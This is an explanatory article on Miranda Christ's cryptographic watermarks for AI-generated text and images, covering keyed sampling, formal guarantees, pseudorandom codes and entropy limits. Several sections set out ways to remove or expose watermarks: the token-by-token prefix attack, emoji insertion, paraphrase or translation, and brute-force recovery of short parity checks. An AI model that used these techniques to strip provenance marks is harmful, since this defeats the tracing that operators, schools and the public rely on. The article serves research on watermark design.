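# Miranda Christ on what cryptographic watermarks can and cannot show about AI-generated content

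## Christ's work and the case for watermarking AI output

A watermark for AI-generated content is a hidden statistical pattern that a model's operator adds to text, images or audio during generation and that a detector can look for later. The term comes from papermaking. From the early 13th century, mills fixed thin wire shapes to their molds, which left marks showing which mill had made the paper or how good it was. AI watermarks similarly help establish provenance, meaning where a piece of content came from, and in particular whether a given model produced it.

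Miranda Christ is a cryptographer who studies what one can prove about watermarks. Christ completed a PhD at Columbia University in 2026, advised by Malkin, a professor there, and Mihalis Yannakakis. Malkin gives the thesis title as *Cryptographic Watermarks for AI-Generated Content*. The work began with *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023), which described a watermark that no efficient test can find without a secret key. In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn (2024) then looked for watermarks that survive some editing. An error-correcting code encodes a message so that a reader can recover it even after some symbols change. In a pseudorandom code, the encoded messages also look like random noise to anyone without the key. Two later papers strengthened these codes: *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes*, which Christ presented in 2025 with Omar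 Alrabiah and three others, and *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025).

The homepage of Christ also lists a manuscript on watermarks for open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. One of its co-authors, Mariana Raykova, supervised Christ's student research at Google in 2024 and 2025 together with Jonathan Katz. The fullest statement of why anyone should want a watermark is a survey by Christ and thirteen co-authors, Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), *SoK*, which appeared at the IEEE's security and privacy conference in 2025. (The title abbreviates "systematization of knowledge", the security field's name for a survey.)

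Nearly all of this is joint work, and cryptographers usually list authors alphabetically, so the papers don't show which opinions are Christ's in particular. Christ did speak alone in a 2025 episode of the Zero Knowledge podcast, *How ZK inspired AI Watermarking with Miranda Christ*. The episode's description credits her with the point that a watermark of this kind changes only how a model's software picks words, not the model itself, so it takes little compute to run.

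### Picking words with a key

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end. This random draw is why two runs on the same prompt usually give different answers, and it is where the watermark is embedded.

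Christ, Gunn and Zamir illustrate the simplest way to watermark text in their slides for *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, using a toy dictionary with words such as apple, arugula, banana and bagel. The operator randomly splits the dictionary into a red list and a green list, keeps the split secret, and makes the model use green words more often than it otherwise would. The split is the key, and whoever holds it can count the green words in a text to see whether there are more than expected.

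Zhao and colleagues give the arithmetic. Before the software turns the model's raw scores into probabilities, it adds a fixed bonus δ to the score of every green token, which multiplies that token's weight by e^δ. With δ = 2, an even choice between a green and a red word becomes an 88% chance of green. The detector then computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of tokens in the text, G the number of green ones, and γ the share of the dictionary that is green. If half the dictionary is green and a 200-word text has 130 green words, z comes to about 4.2. Were each word in an unmarked text a separate coin toss, a score that high would turn up about once in 90,000 texts.

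The slides name two faults. The first, which Christ and colleagues treat as the main problem, is that the watermark distorts what the model writes. If "banana" is on the red list, the model will mention bananas less often. The second is that a person who writes a lot about bagels may be falsely accused, because words in a real text are not independent, as coin tosses are. Suppose "bagel" is green and makes up 30 words of a 200-word article, with the other 170 splitting evenly. Then z is 2.1, a score that coin tosses would reach in only about one text in 60. A detector can avoid this by counting each distinct word once, a fix the slides credit to earlier work by Zhao and others, but this doesn't stop the watermark from distorting the model's writing. Other versions redraw the two lists at every step from the preceding few words, so no word is always on the red list, but as Zhao and colleagues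 note, they still shift the probabilities of each token.

The alternative is to leave the probabilities alone and change how the software generates the random numbers it uses to choose tokens. The slides illustrate this with a model that has only two tokens, 0 and 1. If the model gives 1 a probability of 0.7, ordinary software draws a random number r between 0 and 1, outputs a 1 if r is below 0.7 and a 0 otherwise, and discards r. Watermarking software instead computes r from the secret key, using a function whose results look random to anyone who lacks the key. An outsider looking at that one token sees no difference, because a 1 still appears 70% of the time. The holder of the key can recompute r and will find that low values of r go with 1s and high values with 0s, a link that is absent from text written without the key.

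A single token is very weak evidence of a watermark, but the evidence accumulates over many tokens. If every choice were an even one between two tokens, the detector could use the key to predict each token exactly, and an unrelated text would match twenty predictions in a row about once in a million tries. The detector can work without knowing the model's probabilities, but only if the model had real choices, because a token with a probability near 1 comes out the same whatever r is. Reusing the same r creates patterns across tokens that an outsider might notice, and much of the difficulty in the 2023 paper lies in avoiding them.

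The same idea applies to other media. Many image generators start from random noise, and Cloudflare explains on its company blog that running such a model backwards from a finished picture can often recover roughly the noise it started from. An operator can therefore put a keyed pattern into the noise and check for it later. Christ and Gunn describe the general method as replacing some of a generator's randomness with the output of a pseudorandom code.

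Companies now use keyed sampling in products, though the schemes they have described come from other researchers. Simons (2026) reports in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* that Anthropic built the text watermark it announced for its Claude models in August 2026 on SynthID-Text, a published Google DeepMind method. The watermark sits in what the company calls "low-stakes" choices between words and uses no hidden characters. In December 2026 the French developer Mistral published its own scheme, *Keyrings and TextOrca*, a variant of the method the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022. It does not distort the probability of each token, and Mistral reports that it catches 91 to 95% of marked texts when set to wrongly flag one unmarked text in a thousand.

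### Logs, classifiers and signed records

An AI company could identify its models' output without a watermark by keeping a copy of everything they write and searching the archive for a suspect text. Zhao and colleagues reject this approach because it requires a lot of storage and cooperation between companies, puts private conversations into a searchable record, and cannot cover open models, which people run on their own machines. The privacy objection seems the strongest. The objection about open models applies almost as strongly to watermarks added during sampling, since anyone who runs a model can also choose how to sample from it. Christ's manuscript on open-weight models is an attempt to solve that problem.

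Classifiers are the more serious alternative to watermarking. These programs estimate whether a machine wrote a text, either from statistical traits typical of model output or after training on human and machine examples. They have the large practical advantage of needing no cooperation from whoever ran the model. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues considered them weak because OpenAI had withdrawn its own classifier for poor accuracy and reported error rates seldom fell below one in a thousand. They expected classifiers to do worse as models wrote more like people. A user can also tell the model to evade detection tools, according to the slides.

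Recent studies contradict that judgment on accuracy. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two commercial classifiers, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent frontier models, and neither made a mistake. With a sample that small, though, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of human writing would still have about a one in seven chance of flagging none of the human texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also found very low false-positive rates for both products on application essays when only the label "AI" counted as a positive. Counting "mixed" verdicts and GPTZero's less confident calls as well raised GPTZero's rate about tenfold. General-purpose language models can now do the same job. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports near-zero false-positive rates for them, and one model cost $27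 per thousand documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

The classifiers do much worse on text that has been edited or reworded. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) used research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which no chatbot can have written. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals. After an AI had lightly edited the same abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. Whether those flags are errors depends on whether the aim is to detect any AI editing or only AI authorship. The classifiers failed more clearly on AI rewrites that had been reworded again to seem human, fewer than 4% of which remained detectable. The two products also disagree. In a balanced sample of 1,000 newspaper articles, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found 118 conflicting verdicts, and in 108 of them Pangram labeled the article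 as AI and GPTZero labeled it as human.

Rewording can defeat watermarks too, so classifiers' failure on reworded text is not a decisive argument for watermarking. Two of the survey's other arguments are stronger. First, a classifier's error rate is measured on a particular collection of texts and may not hold for a different group of writers or for next year's prose. With a well-designed watermark, the operator can calculate the false-alarm rate, because the key is random and the human author never saw it. Mistral's setting of one false alarm in a thousand is no better than the figure that Zhao and colleagues held against classifiers in 2024, but the operator can make it stricter, though the detector will then miss more marked text. Second, a watermark can point to one company's model, and in some designs to a version or a user, whereas most classifiers indicate only that a machine wrote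 the text.

Signed metadata is another way to show where content came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which grew out of projects founded by Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft, the New York Times and others, sets standards for attaching to a file a signed record of who made it, when, and how it was edited. Zhao and colleagues regard such a record as more trustworthy than ordinary metadata, which people can alter. It can also authenticate a genuine photograph, which no AI watermark does. But the record is separate from the content itself, so someone who copies a paragraph into an email leaves it behind, whereas a watermark in the choice of words is copied with the text. The two methods can be used together.

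### What the marks are for

Christ and co-authors make slightly stronger claims for watermarking in some papers than in others. Christ and colleagues open their 2025 paper by calling watermarks "an essential tool for identifying AI-generated content". In the survey, Zhao and colleagues write that watermarking is "not a silver bullet" for the risks of generative AI, though they expect it to play a crucial part in reducing them. The two statements are compatible, since identifying content is a narrower job than preventing harm from it, and how much identification helps prevent harm depends on the use.

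Both the survey and the slides list misinformation first. A mark could help investigators trace false stories to a source, and the slides mention mass online campaigns in particular. The survey adds that readers could tell human from machine-made material if all AI content carried a flag. As long as some capable models leave no mark, though, the lack of a mark is hardly evidence of a human author, although finding one is still evidence that a model was involved. The same problem limits the use of watermarks against fraud. Bulk scams are easy to filter today because thousands of people receive nearly the same message, but Zhao and colleagues worry that a model could write a different one for each victim. A watermark would give those messages a shared feature again, unless the scammer picks a model without one.

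The survey cites student cheating as a reason for watermarking, because schools need to confirm that a person wrote an essay. Strictly, a watermark cannot confirm this, but it can show that a particular model supplied some of the words, which may be enough for a teacher. A calculable false-positive rate matters most here because a mistake harms an individual student. A watermark also cannot show whether the help was improper. Christ and colleagues raise this question in their slides, with the examples of a user who asks ChatGPT to make an email more formal or to correct its grammar, but leave it open.

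Keeping AI text out of training data seems to be the easiest use of watermarks to defend. Models trained on the output of earlier models can degrade over successive rounds, an effect known as model collapse, so developers want to filter AI text out of the data they collect from the web. Hardly anyone who posts AI text has a reason to remove the watermark first, so Zhao and colleagues single this out as a case where even a fragile watermark is useful.

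The last use on the survey's list is attribution, which may concern the company rather than the user. If somebody publishes a harmful text and says a certain model wrote it, and the developer denies this, a watermark could help show who is right. A customer might also want proof that an image came from a model trained on properly licensed data. In both cases the watermark has to meet a higher standard than in the other uses, because somebody may gain by planting it in content the model didn't produce. A detector that tolerates editing will still find the watermark after a person has changed a few words of a harmless answer to make it vile. Zhao and colleagues therefore want two separate tests: one that tolerates edits, for spotting AI text in circulation, and a strict one that accepts only the model's exact output, for blaming the model.

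## What the first scheme proves, and why it needs unpredictable text

Keyed sampling is appealing because it seems to leave a model's writing unchanged while letting the operator calculate how often the detector will wrongly flag a text. In their 2023 paper on undetectable watermarks, Christ and colleagues defined both properties exactly and proved that one scheme meets the definitions for every language model. However, the scheme reliably marks only text in which the model had enough real choices about what to write.

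### Three guarantees

They define a watermarking scheme as three programs. Setup draws a random secret key. Wat takes a prompt and the key and writes a response. Detect takes a text and the key and outputs true or false, without access to the prompt or the model's probabilities. A security parameter λ, roughly the length of the key in bits, sets how strong the scheme is. A probability is negligible, written negl(λ), if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as λ grows.

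Undetectability means that for every efficient program D,

|Pr[D(Model, Model) = 1] − Pr[D(Model, Wat) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ).

D can query two systems. One is always the original model, and the other is either the original again or the watermarked version. D can make as many queries as its running time allows and can choose each one based on the earlier outputs, which cryptographers call adaptive querying. It then outputs 1 or 0 as its guess about the second system, and the inequality means that D is almost equally likely to output 1 in either case.

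Undetectability also means that no quality test a computer can run in reasonable time will show a loss from the watermark, even a test that nobody has thought of yet. If the watermark made the model worse at arithmetic, for example, D could give both systems the same problems and tell them apart by their scores. If an operator published the key, anyone could run Detect, so the watermark would no longer be undetectable, but the text would be no worse.

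Soundness means that for every text x,

Pr[Detect(x) = true] ≤ negl(λ),

where the probability is over the random choice of key. The text can be anything, including a very repetitive article about bagels or an essay by someone writing in a second language, a group that Christ and colleagues worry existing classifiers may accuse more often. What matters is that the text doesn't depend on the key. Somebody who has studied the model's marked output could write a text that does depend on it, and soundness gives no protection against that kind of forgery.

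Completeness is the promise that Detect will find the mark, and it needs a condition, because a model that is certain of its answer leaves no room for one. Christ and colleagues measure the room by the answer's empirical entropy,

H(x) = −log₂ Pr[the model gives answer x to this prompt].

An answer that the model gives one time in 1,024 has 10 bits. A scheme is complete above a threshold b(L), where L is the length of the answer, if

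Pr[Detect(x) = false and H(x) ≥ b(L)] ≤ negl(λ).

The definition uses the entropy of the actual answer because the average over all answers can be misleading. For example, a model might return an empty answer 99% of the time and otherwise write 100,000 random binary digits. Its average entropy would be over 1,000 bits, but 99% of its answers would contain no text to watermark.

Completeness as stated also covers only a single prompt, whereas ordinary users read one answer before writing their next prompt. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) proved that the 2023 scheme's detection guarantee still holds under such adaptive prompting.

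All three proofs assume only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. Cryptographers can use any one-way function to build a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs no efficient program can tell from random ones. The proofs must assume some limit on an outsider's computing power. Christ and colleagues show that an outsider with unlimited time could collect a moderate number of answers, try every possible key, and look for one that flags the second system's answers much more often than the original model's.

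### From one answer to many

The scheme works on tokens that are either 0 or 1. An operator can apply it to an ordinary vocabulary by writing each token as a string of binary digits (about 17 for GPT-4's 100,277 tokens) and generating the digits one by one.

The software then chooses each digit by the rule from the earlier two-token example. It outputs 1 if a keyed number u between 0 and 1 is at most p, the model's probability of a 1, and 0 otherwise. With a fresh u for every digit, a single answer has the same distribution as it would without the watermark.

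The scheme runs into a problem when the model gives more than one answer. If the operator computes u from the key and the digit's position alone, the first digit of every answer gets the same u. A user who asks for a coin toss in 20 separate conversations will then get the same side every time, which would happen with an unwatermarked model in only about one of every 500,000 such runs. *Lecture 8* (Gao and Wang, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT course, describes an even simpler test, which is to send the same prompt twice and see whether the two answers are identical.

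Each answer therefore needs its own identifier, which goes into the pseudorandom function together with the key and the position. The operator could number the answers, but it would then have to keep a count across all its servers, and the detector would have to try every number. A random label avoids the counting, but the detector still needs the label, and printing it in the text would reveal the watermark.

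The scheme solves this by using the opening of the answer as the label. The software samples the first tokens with real randomness and no watermark, and adds up −log₂ of the probability of each token it picks. When the total reaches λ bits, that opening becomes the seed. The software then computes each later u from the key, the seed and the position. The detector has the text, so it can try every opening as the seed and check whether the rest of the text fits the resulting values of u.

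The running total makes this safe. An opening with λ bits of entropy had at most a 1 in 2^λ chance of appearing, so two answers will almost never share a seed, whatever the prompts. If a user forces a predictable answer, the total never reaches λ and the software never starts adding the watermark.

In their slides, Christ and colleagues illustrate the method with an essay on music and mathematics whose seed has 40 bits. That would be too few for a popular service, because among a million answers to one prompt, the chance that two share a seed could exceed one in three. With 128 bits, that chance would be negligible even among a trillion answers.

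A reader who copies only the middle of an answer loses the seed, so a second version of the scheme works in blocks. The first block is ordinary text and seeds the second. Once the second block has enough entropy, it seeds the third, and so on. An excerpt can be detected if it contains two consecutive blocks intact. The detector isn't given the block boundaries, so it tries every possibility, and the number of combinations grows with the cube of the excerpt's length.

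### What Aaronson's method hides

While on leave at OpenAI, Scott Aaronson had already proposed deriving the random choices from the text itself. He explained in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (November 2022) that a keyed function assigns a number to every short run of consecutive tokens. If several next tokens are equally likely, the software picks the one that completes the run with the highest number, and an adjusted rule covers unequal probabilities. The detector adds up the numbers over the whole text and checks whether the sum is unusually high. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, built a prototype that gave a reasonable signal with a few hundred tokens.

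The two methods differ in how much of the preceding text goes into the function. Aaronson told the podcast AXRP (2023) that the runs were five tokens long, so the choice of each token depended on the four before it. Four-token phrases recur all the time, and whenever one does, the function returns the same numbers and the same continuation tends to be chosen again. Christ and colleagues state that the marked and unmarked models are indistinguishable only as long as no two outputs share a stretch of that length. A curious user can break that condition by asking the model to continue the same phrase a hundred times.

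Aaronson's method thus hides the mark in any one token, or in one answer without repeated phrases, but not across many answers. Mistral reports that its own variant does not distort the probability of each token, but this property also concerns single tokens and is weaker than undetectability. A user who wants one email won't notice the difference, but it matters more to someone who asks for 200 slogans or survey responses and needs them to vary as they would without a watermark.

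Longer runs would hide the mark better, but changing a single word would then spoil more of them. On the podcast, Aaronson gave a rule of thumb that if people might change one word in K, the runs should be shorter than K words. Christ and colleagues chose concealment. Their seed can be long, and changing one token destroys it. In his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson credited Christ, Gunn and Zamir, among others, with insights well beyond his own. He also said that OpenAI had never deployed his method, partly because it feared losing customers to a competitor, and that Google's SynthID does something extremely similar.

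### The detector in numbers

After guessing a seed, the detector recomputes every u and scores each token ln(1/u) if it is a 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is a 0. In text written without the key, u is independent of the token, and the score averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1.

In marked text, a 1 appears only when u is at most p, so ln(1/u) is at least ln(1/p). The score is then ln(1/p) plus a random amount that again averages 1. The same holds for a 0, with 1 − p in place of p. Averaging over the two cases gives

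1 + p ln(1/p) + (1 − p) ln(1/(1 − p)),

which is 1 plus the token's entropy in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one bit is 0.693 nats). Over n tokens the excess adds up to n times the entropy, while the random variation in the total grows only as √n. The table shows how much marked text it takes before the average score stands five standard deviations above that of unmarked text.

| Probability of the likelier token | Entropy per token, in nats | Two-valued tokens needed | Total entropy, in bits |
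|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 52 | 52 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 237 | 111 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | about 8,000 | about 640 |
| 0.999 | 0.008 | about 400,000 | about 4,600 |

Unmarked texts score above five standard deviations more often than a bell curve would predict, because the scores have a long upper tail. At 52 tokens, an unmarked text passes that cutoff about once in 77,000 tries, compared with once in 3.5 million for a bell curve, and each extra seed the detector tries gives the text another chance to pass. The cutoff would also miss about half of marked texts at that length, because their scores vary around an average of five standard deviations. With four times the text, 208 tokens at even odds, the same cutoff would miss almost none.

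Splitting words into binary digits also means the detector needs more text. Suppose each ordinary token carries one bit of entropy but takes up 17 digits. All 17 digits add random variation to the score, so the detector needs about 880 tokens instead of 52. Christ and colleagues mention that an operator could reduce this number by giving common tokens shorter codes.

The detector in the paper uses a much stricter cutoff than five. It flags a stretch of n tokens if the score exceeds n + λ√n, which is λ standard deviations above chance. With that cutoff, the theorem guarantees detection of a complete answer of L binary tokens if its empirical entropy is at least

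(4/ln 2) · λ√L ≈ 5.8 λ√L bits.

The figure doubles for an excerpt of length L, because the excerpt may begin partway through a block and must still contain a whole seed followed by a whole marked block.

The proof uses larger constants than a practical detector needs. With λ = 40 and an answer of 10,000 binary tokens, the threshold is about 23,000 bits, more than twice what the answer would contain if every token were a fair coin toss. Even for coin tosses, the guarantee begins only at around 53,000 binary tokens, or about 3,100 ordinary ones. A real detector could use a lower cutoff and work on much shorter texts, but its operator would have to calculate the false-alarm rate directly instead of taking it from the theorem.

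It is also unclear whether the threshold has to grow with length at all. Christ and colleagues describe a simpler scheme that needs only 6λ bits at any length. It generates whole answers and discards them until a keyed function of the answer returns b zeros. But at b = 10, it would wrongly flag one text in 1,024 and generate about a thousand answers for each one it kept. They leave open whether a sound and efficient scheme can match the 6λ threshold.

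### Predictable text

The last rows of the table show that facts are hard to watermark. If a user types "repeat this sentence", the model has no choice of words, so the answer carries no watermark, however long it is. Aaronson gives the examples of a list of prime numbers, where only the spacing and formatting can vary a little, and the phrase "The ball rolls down the", after which GPT gave "hill" a probability of more than 99%.

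A better scheme would not get around this. In *Lecture 7*, notes from the same MIT course, Mantri and Wang (2026) consider a question that a person and a model would answer in exactly the same words. A detector can't flag the model's answer without also wrongly flagging the person's. Christ and colleagues prove more generally that if a sound scheme marks a noticeable share of answers with at most t bits of entropy, an outsider can detect the watermark with a number of queries that grows exponentially in t. An answer with 4 bits turns up about once in 16 tries, so anyone who repeats the question a few thousand times can measure its frequency and notice a change. They couldn't do this for an answer with 100 bits, because in practice it would never turn up twice.

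Most text lies between these extremes. Christ and colleagues cite linguistic research that entropy per word stays roughly constant through a text, and report that the output of popular language models behaves the same way. So for a given kind of writing, a text has enough entropy roughly when it is long enough. The length needed varies steeply between kinds of writing because it grows with the inverse square of the entropy per token, so text with half the entropy per token must be four times as long. Aaronson's theorem for his own method has the same form.

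The slides by Christ and colleagues plot the bits per token for two requests to a GPT-3.5 model, one for an essay and one for a proof that independent set, a standard problem in computer science, reduces to another, 3SAT. An essay can start almost anywhere and develop in many ways, but a proof has to introduce particular objects and show particular things about them, so much of its wording follows from what came before. Code is similar, though it leaves some freedom in names, comments and layout. The watermark that Anthropic announced for Claude in 2026 is also sparse in code and factual text.

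This limit affects some of the uses that Christ and co-authors have in mind more than others. Propaganda, fake reviews and student essays are long and loosely constrained, which suits a watermark well. Answers that a student copies for a mathematics problem set, or a short false claim posted online, may contain no detectable watermark.

The 2023 scheme works with very low entropy per token, but only if long blocks of text survive unchanged. Later schemes based on pseudorandom codes tolerate scattered changes but need more entropy per token, an amount that grows with vocabulary size or the security parameter. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) presents a scheme that also tolerates edits but needs much less entropy. In a sufficiently long stretch of text, a constant fraction of the tokens must each have at least one bit of entropy, meaning the model gave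 the chosen token a probability of at most one half, but the other tokens can be completely predictable.

Their scheme uses a secret function to label every token in the vocabulary 0 or 1, and chooses tokens so that the labels in the text tend to match a codeword from a pseudorandom code. At each step, the software draws two candidate tokens from the model. If their labels differ, it outputs the one that matches the next bit of the codeword. If the labels agree, it picks either one. The codeword looks random, so to an outsider this is the same as drawing two tokens and tossing a coin to choose between them, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

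For a token with one bit of entropy, the two draws differ at least half the time, and different tokens get different labels half the time. The software can therefore steer the choice in at least a quarter of cases. In the rest, the label matches the codeword by luck half the time. The overall match rate is therefore at least 5/8, compared with 1/2 by chance, and over a long text the error-correcting code can recover the codeword from that small advantage.

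Mazor and colleagues prove that this mark survives random substitutions in just under half of the tokens. They assume that learning parity with noise, a well-studied problem, is very hard, which is a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions. "Random" means that each replacement depends only on the token it replaces, as when someone swaps in synonyms from a list without looking at the rest of the sentence.

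Their guarantees against deletions come with more conditions. One version assumes that the scheme's own errors fall evenly across the text, which they call unrealistic for most natural language. Another needs a kind of code that nobody has built yet. A third tolerates deliberate edits of every kind, but only to a very small fraction of the text, and it relies on the newer and less tested assumption behind the 2025 paper by Christ, Golowich and colleagues. In all of the versions, the required entropy can be spread more thinly over a long text, but the text as a whole must still contain plenty of it, so none of them can mark a list of primes.

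## Editing, paraphrasing and the impossibility of an unremovable watermark

Even in long, loosely constrained prose, a watermark has to survive whatever people do to the text afterwards. In their slides, Christ and colleagues give two reasons why no scheme can achieve the ideal of making it provably hard to produce text without the mark. Anyone can copy a passage that a human wrote, which a sound detector will almost never flag. The attacker may also simply know how to write, like a high school student. Calling a watermark robust therefore means little without specifying which changes it survives and what kind of person makes them.

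Someone who can't write an essay can still get an unmarked one from a watermarked model. In their 2023 paper, Christ and colleagues prove that this is possible with every undetectable watermark, provided users can fix how a reply begins. The attacker asks for an answer and keeps only its first token, then asks for an answer that starts with that token and keeps the next one, repeating this until the text is finished. Each token must follow the original model's probabilities almost exactly, because otherwise a user could repeat the same request many times, measure the difference and detect the watermark. The finished text is therefore almost indistinguishable from the original model's output, which doesn't depend on the key, so the detector won't flag it. In the 2023 scheme, every answer opens with an unmarked seed, and the attacker takes tokens only from that opening.

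The attack takes one request per token. Christ and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, an 8,000-token answer from GPT-4 would cost $960 this way, compared with 48 cents for an ordinary one, and called the attack probably impractical. But nearly all of the $960 pays for the model to reread the growing text, so the cost rises with the square of the length. A 500-token email would have cost less than $4 at the same prices.

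Simpler tricks work against particular schemes. A user can ask the model to put an emoji between every two words and then delete the emojis, so that no two neighboring tokens in the remaining text were neighbors when the model generated them. This removes the watermark in both the 2023 scheme and Aaronson's, which need unbroken runs of tokens. Designers can adapt such schemes to a regular pattern of emojis, but Christ and Gunn knew of no fix if the model inserts the emojis at random.

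### Hidden parity checks

In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn remove the need for an intact seed. Every answer gets a fresh random-looking codeword, but all codewords are built from the same secret parity checks. Each check is a small set of positions whose bits must add up to an even number, and the detection key is the list of these sets. To make a codeword, the software draws a random string that satisfies every check and then flips some of its bits at random. Without this noise, an outsider who collected enough codewords could find the checks by solving linear equations. The noise turns that task into the problem of learning parity with noise, which is presumed to be hard.

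The software then steers the text toward the codeword. Suppose again that the model gives 1 a probability of 0.7. If the codeword has a 1 at that position, the software outputs a 1. If it has a 0, the software outputs a 1 with probability 0.4. The codeword bit looks like a fair coin toss, so a 1 still appears 70% of the time. But the output agrees with the codeword 80% of the time. Even before anyone edits the text, it is in effect a copy of the codeword with 20% of the bits flipped.

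To detect the mark, the operator counts how many checks hold. In an unrelated text about half of them do. If a fraction f of the bits has flipped at random, a check on t bits holds with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2f)^t / 2,

because it fails only when an odd number of its bits have flipped. With f = 0.2, a check on 3 bits holds with probability 0.608. Chance alone moves a count of r checks by about √r/2, so about 540 checks are enough to put the count five standard deviations above one half. A check on 10 bits holds with probability only 0.503, and the detector then needs about 680,000 of them.

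The table also shows the effect of replacing a fifth of the words at random, assuming that each word in the vocabulary stands for a single bit. Half of the new words carry the same bit as the words they replaced, so a tenth of the bits change, and the share of bits that differ from the codeword rises from 20% to 26%.

| Bits per check | Checks needed, 20% flipped | Checks needed, 26% flipped | Sets of positions to search in a 1,000-bit codeword |
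|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 540 | 2,000 | 166 million |
| 5 | 4,100 | 39,000 | 8 trillion |
| 10 | 680,000 | 59 million | 2.6 × 10²³ |

A codeword can't have more independent checks than it has bits, so the middle columns also give a rough minimum for the length of text in tokens. Three-bit checks work on a page or two of prose, while ten-bit checks need several novels. But an outsider can find small checks by trying every possible set of positions on a large collection of marked texts, and a laptop can test 166 million sets of three positions. The most robust version of one image watermark built on these codes used three-bit checks, and Christ and colleagues note in their December 2025 paper that an attacker could recover its key this way.

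Christ and Gunn compromise by letting the size of the checks grow with the logarithm of the codeword's length n. The detector then still works with any fixed share of flipped bits below one half, and searching for the checks takes about n^(log n) steps, which grows faster than any polynomial. The proof that codewords look random assumes that learning parity with noise is hard even for attackers who can run for about 2^√n steps.

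Deleting words causes a different problem, because every later bit shifts and the detector reads the wrong ones. Christ and Gunn solve this by replacing each codeword bit with a block of random bits whose majority equals that bit. If someone deletes words at random, all the blocks shrink by about the same proportion. The detector divides the remaining text into equal blocks and takes the majority of each, which is right more often than not. This method handles any constant rate of random deletion in text that seldom repeats words, but deletions concentrated in one place would misalign the blocks.

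### Edits chosen by an opponent

Random changes are a poor model of a person trying to remove a watermark, because that person may have seen many marked texts and may be able to run the detector. In *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes*, Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues (2024) retell an example of a model that leaves out the watermark whenever the prompt contains marked text. This doesn't make the watermark easier to remove with random edits, but a user can get unmarked text without editing anything by pasting the model's first answer into the next prompt.

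They prove that Christ and Gunn's codes have no such weakness. Even someone who has seen any number of codewords would have to substitute about half the bits to hide the mark. The limit falls to a quarter if the code carries even a one-bit message. Two codewords with different messages typically differ in about half their positions, so an attacker can construct a string that differs from each in about a quarter of positions, and no decoder can determine which message to read. Alrabiah and colleagues use such a message-carrying code for their strongest result, which also covers attackers who query the detector, so that result has the same limit of a quarter.

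These results cover only substitutions. That is enough for many image generators, which represent each picture as a fixed-length list of numbers. Changing the picture changes entries in the list without adding or removing any. In text, however, inserting one word shifts everything after it.

In December 2025 Christ and colleagues, now including Noah Golowich, Ankur Moitra and Daniel Wichs, published a code that withstands insertions, deletions and substitutions in the worst possible places, even if the editor holds the key and has unlimited computing power. It uses a Reed–Solomon code instead of small checks, so each codeword starts as a list of values of a low-degree polynomial. The software shuffles the positions, relabels the possible values at each position using a separate secret table, and replaces a constant share of the values with random ones. It then writes each value in binary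 next to its position number, so the detector can still place it after the surrounding text has moved.

An editor who may change only a small share of the text must leave many of these short strings nearly intact. The detector therefore tries every string within a few edits of each short stretch, undoes the scrambling with the key, and looks for a low-degree polynomial that passes through enough of the candidates. Unrelated text almost never produces such a polynomial. Knowing the key doesn't help the editor, because the proof depends only on the number of edits. An editor who knew the earlier codes' checks could break those codes with far fewer changes.

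Undetectability now depends on a new assumption, the permuted codes conjecture, under which codewords scrambled in these three ways look random to every efficient test, as long as the original code is linear and any small group of positions in it is already uniformly random. The evidence is mixed but fairly encouraging. The conjecture follows from an older one about "permuted puzzles", which cryptographers introduced for private database lookups. For codes with few possible values per position, Christ and colleagues also prove that a small number of scrambled codewords looks random even to someone with unlimited computing power. However, the text watermark uses a variant with many possible values, which this proof doesn't cover. All three kinds of scrambling are necessary, since there are known attacks on versions that omit any one of them. When they published, Christ and colleagues had found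 no counterexample to the full conjecture. If one turns up, outsiders may be able to detect the mark, though the code would tolerate as many edits as before.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as entropy falls. If the model's choices carry α bits of entropy per token, the theorem allows an edit rate that scales as α⁷, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the entropy therefore divides the permitted share of edits by about 128, and cutting the entropy to a tenth divides it by about ten million. The theorem gives no numerical constant, so an operator can't use it to calculate how many words a student could change in a given essay. A later bound by Mazor and colleagues has no explicit seventh power, but it uses a different measure of entropy, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

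None of these guarantees covers a thorough paraphrase. "The committee postponed its decision until March" and "Expect no ruling from this panel before spring" say much the same thing without sharing a word, so under a bound on edits the second counts as a new text. Translation also replaces every token. Aaronson describes a student who asks ChatGPT for a term paper in French and then runs it through Google Translate. In 2023 Christ and colleagues pointed out that this could badly damage the writing, depending on the model's fluency and the translator's quality. The damage lessens as both improve.

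### Watermarks in the Sand

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark strong if no efficient attacker can remove it without a significant loss of quality, and weak if it resists only a specified set of changes. All of Christ's schemes are weak by this definition. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible under certain premises, even if the detector is secret and the attacker doesn't know which scheme the operator uses.

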